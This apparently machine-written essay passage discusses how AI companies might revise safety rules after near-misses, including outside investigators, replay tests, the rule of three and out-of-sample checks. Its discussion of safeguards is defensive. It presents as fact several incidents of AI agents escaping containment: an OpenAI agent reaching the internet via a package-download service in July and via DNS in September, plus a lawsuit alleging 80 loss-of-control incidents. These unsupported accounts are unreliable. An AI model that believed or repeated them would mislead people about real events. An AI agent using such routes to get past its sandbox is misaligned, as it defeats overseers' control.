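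Legal advice may discourage companies from publishing what they learn from a near-miss. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In The National Law Review, lawyers advise companies to consider having counsel direct incident investigations, which can keep the findings out of court. If a company follows this advice, others may be unable to use its findings. One solution is for the company to keep its legal advice private while an outside investigator publishes the facts, the causes and the revised estimate.

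The check for similar faults should cover the general kind of failure as well as the component that failed. In July the agents reached the internet through an internal service for downloading software packages, and in September an agent reached it through DNS. An engineer might have found the DNS route in July by asking how else an agent could send a message outside, but not by asking whether the package service was secure. The American agencies recommend pausing similar agents and checking whether they were involved or had the same weaknesses.

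Completing a list of safety measures does not show that they work, so a company should relax a rule only after the measures pass a test. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August once new requirements were in place, and 23 days later an agent in training reached the outside internet. A company could require that a strong model fail in all of 300 varied attempts to reach the internet. By the rule of three, that would put the success rate below about 1%, at least for that model and those kinds of attempt. OpenAI already has its models make such attempts, so it could publish a condition like this.

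Before restarting, a company following the American guidance should also replay the incident to confirm that the stronger controls would have caught it, test that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and record how much remaining risk it has accepted. The O-ring waivers suggest that nobody responsible for keeping a project on schedule should be able to suspend its limit on their own.

Companies would be more reluctant to tighten a rule if they had no way to relax it later. OpenAI's monitoring is expensive, and a competitor without it can train more cheaply. OpenAI's proposal for shared industry limits would let the limits rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. InfoCom reports that the company would judge whether a model may pass the first limit mainly by how well people can monitor it. That condition is sensible after a summer in which an unmonitored model escaped, but no one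 can tell whether confidence has grown without a way to measure it.

### Do revisions just fit the rules to the last accident?

People who revise a rule after every event may protect themselves well against a repeat of a past accident without becoming any safer from a different one. They may also be reacting to chance. Suppose a company averages four near-misses every six months, with only random variation. About one six-month period in 20 will have eight or more. If the company then adds a useless safeguard, the next period will still have four on average, and the safeguard will appear to have halved the number.

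The objection is a good argument against changing a threshold in proportion to the latest count, but a weaker one against updating the estimate, because the updating formula already gives a single event appropriate weight. A company can update the estimate after every event and change its thresholds only when a trigger it chose in advance is met.

Narrow revisions are harder to avoid. The details of a bad event are vivid to the people responding to it, and public pressure gives a company a reason to fix the publicized fault. OpenAI's new test and its replay are both based on the July break-in, so good results on them are partly evidence that the company has learned to prevent that particular break-in.

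Machine-learning researchers deal with the same problem by testing a model on data they did not use to train it. A company could likewise design its new safeguards using July's events, then replay the September escape and other companies' break-ins to see whether the safeguards catch those too. If they caught July's agents but missed the others, the revision would be too narrow. The test would require companies to share detailed records of what their agents did. The American guidance already recommends that companies share such records with the organisations their agents affect.
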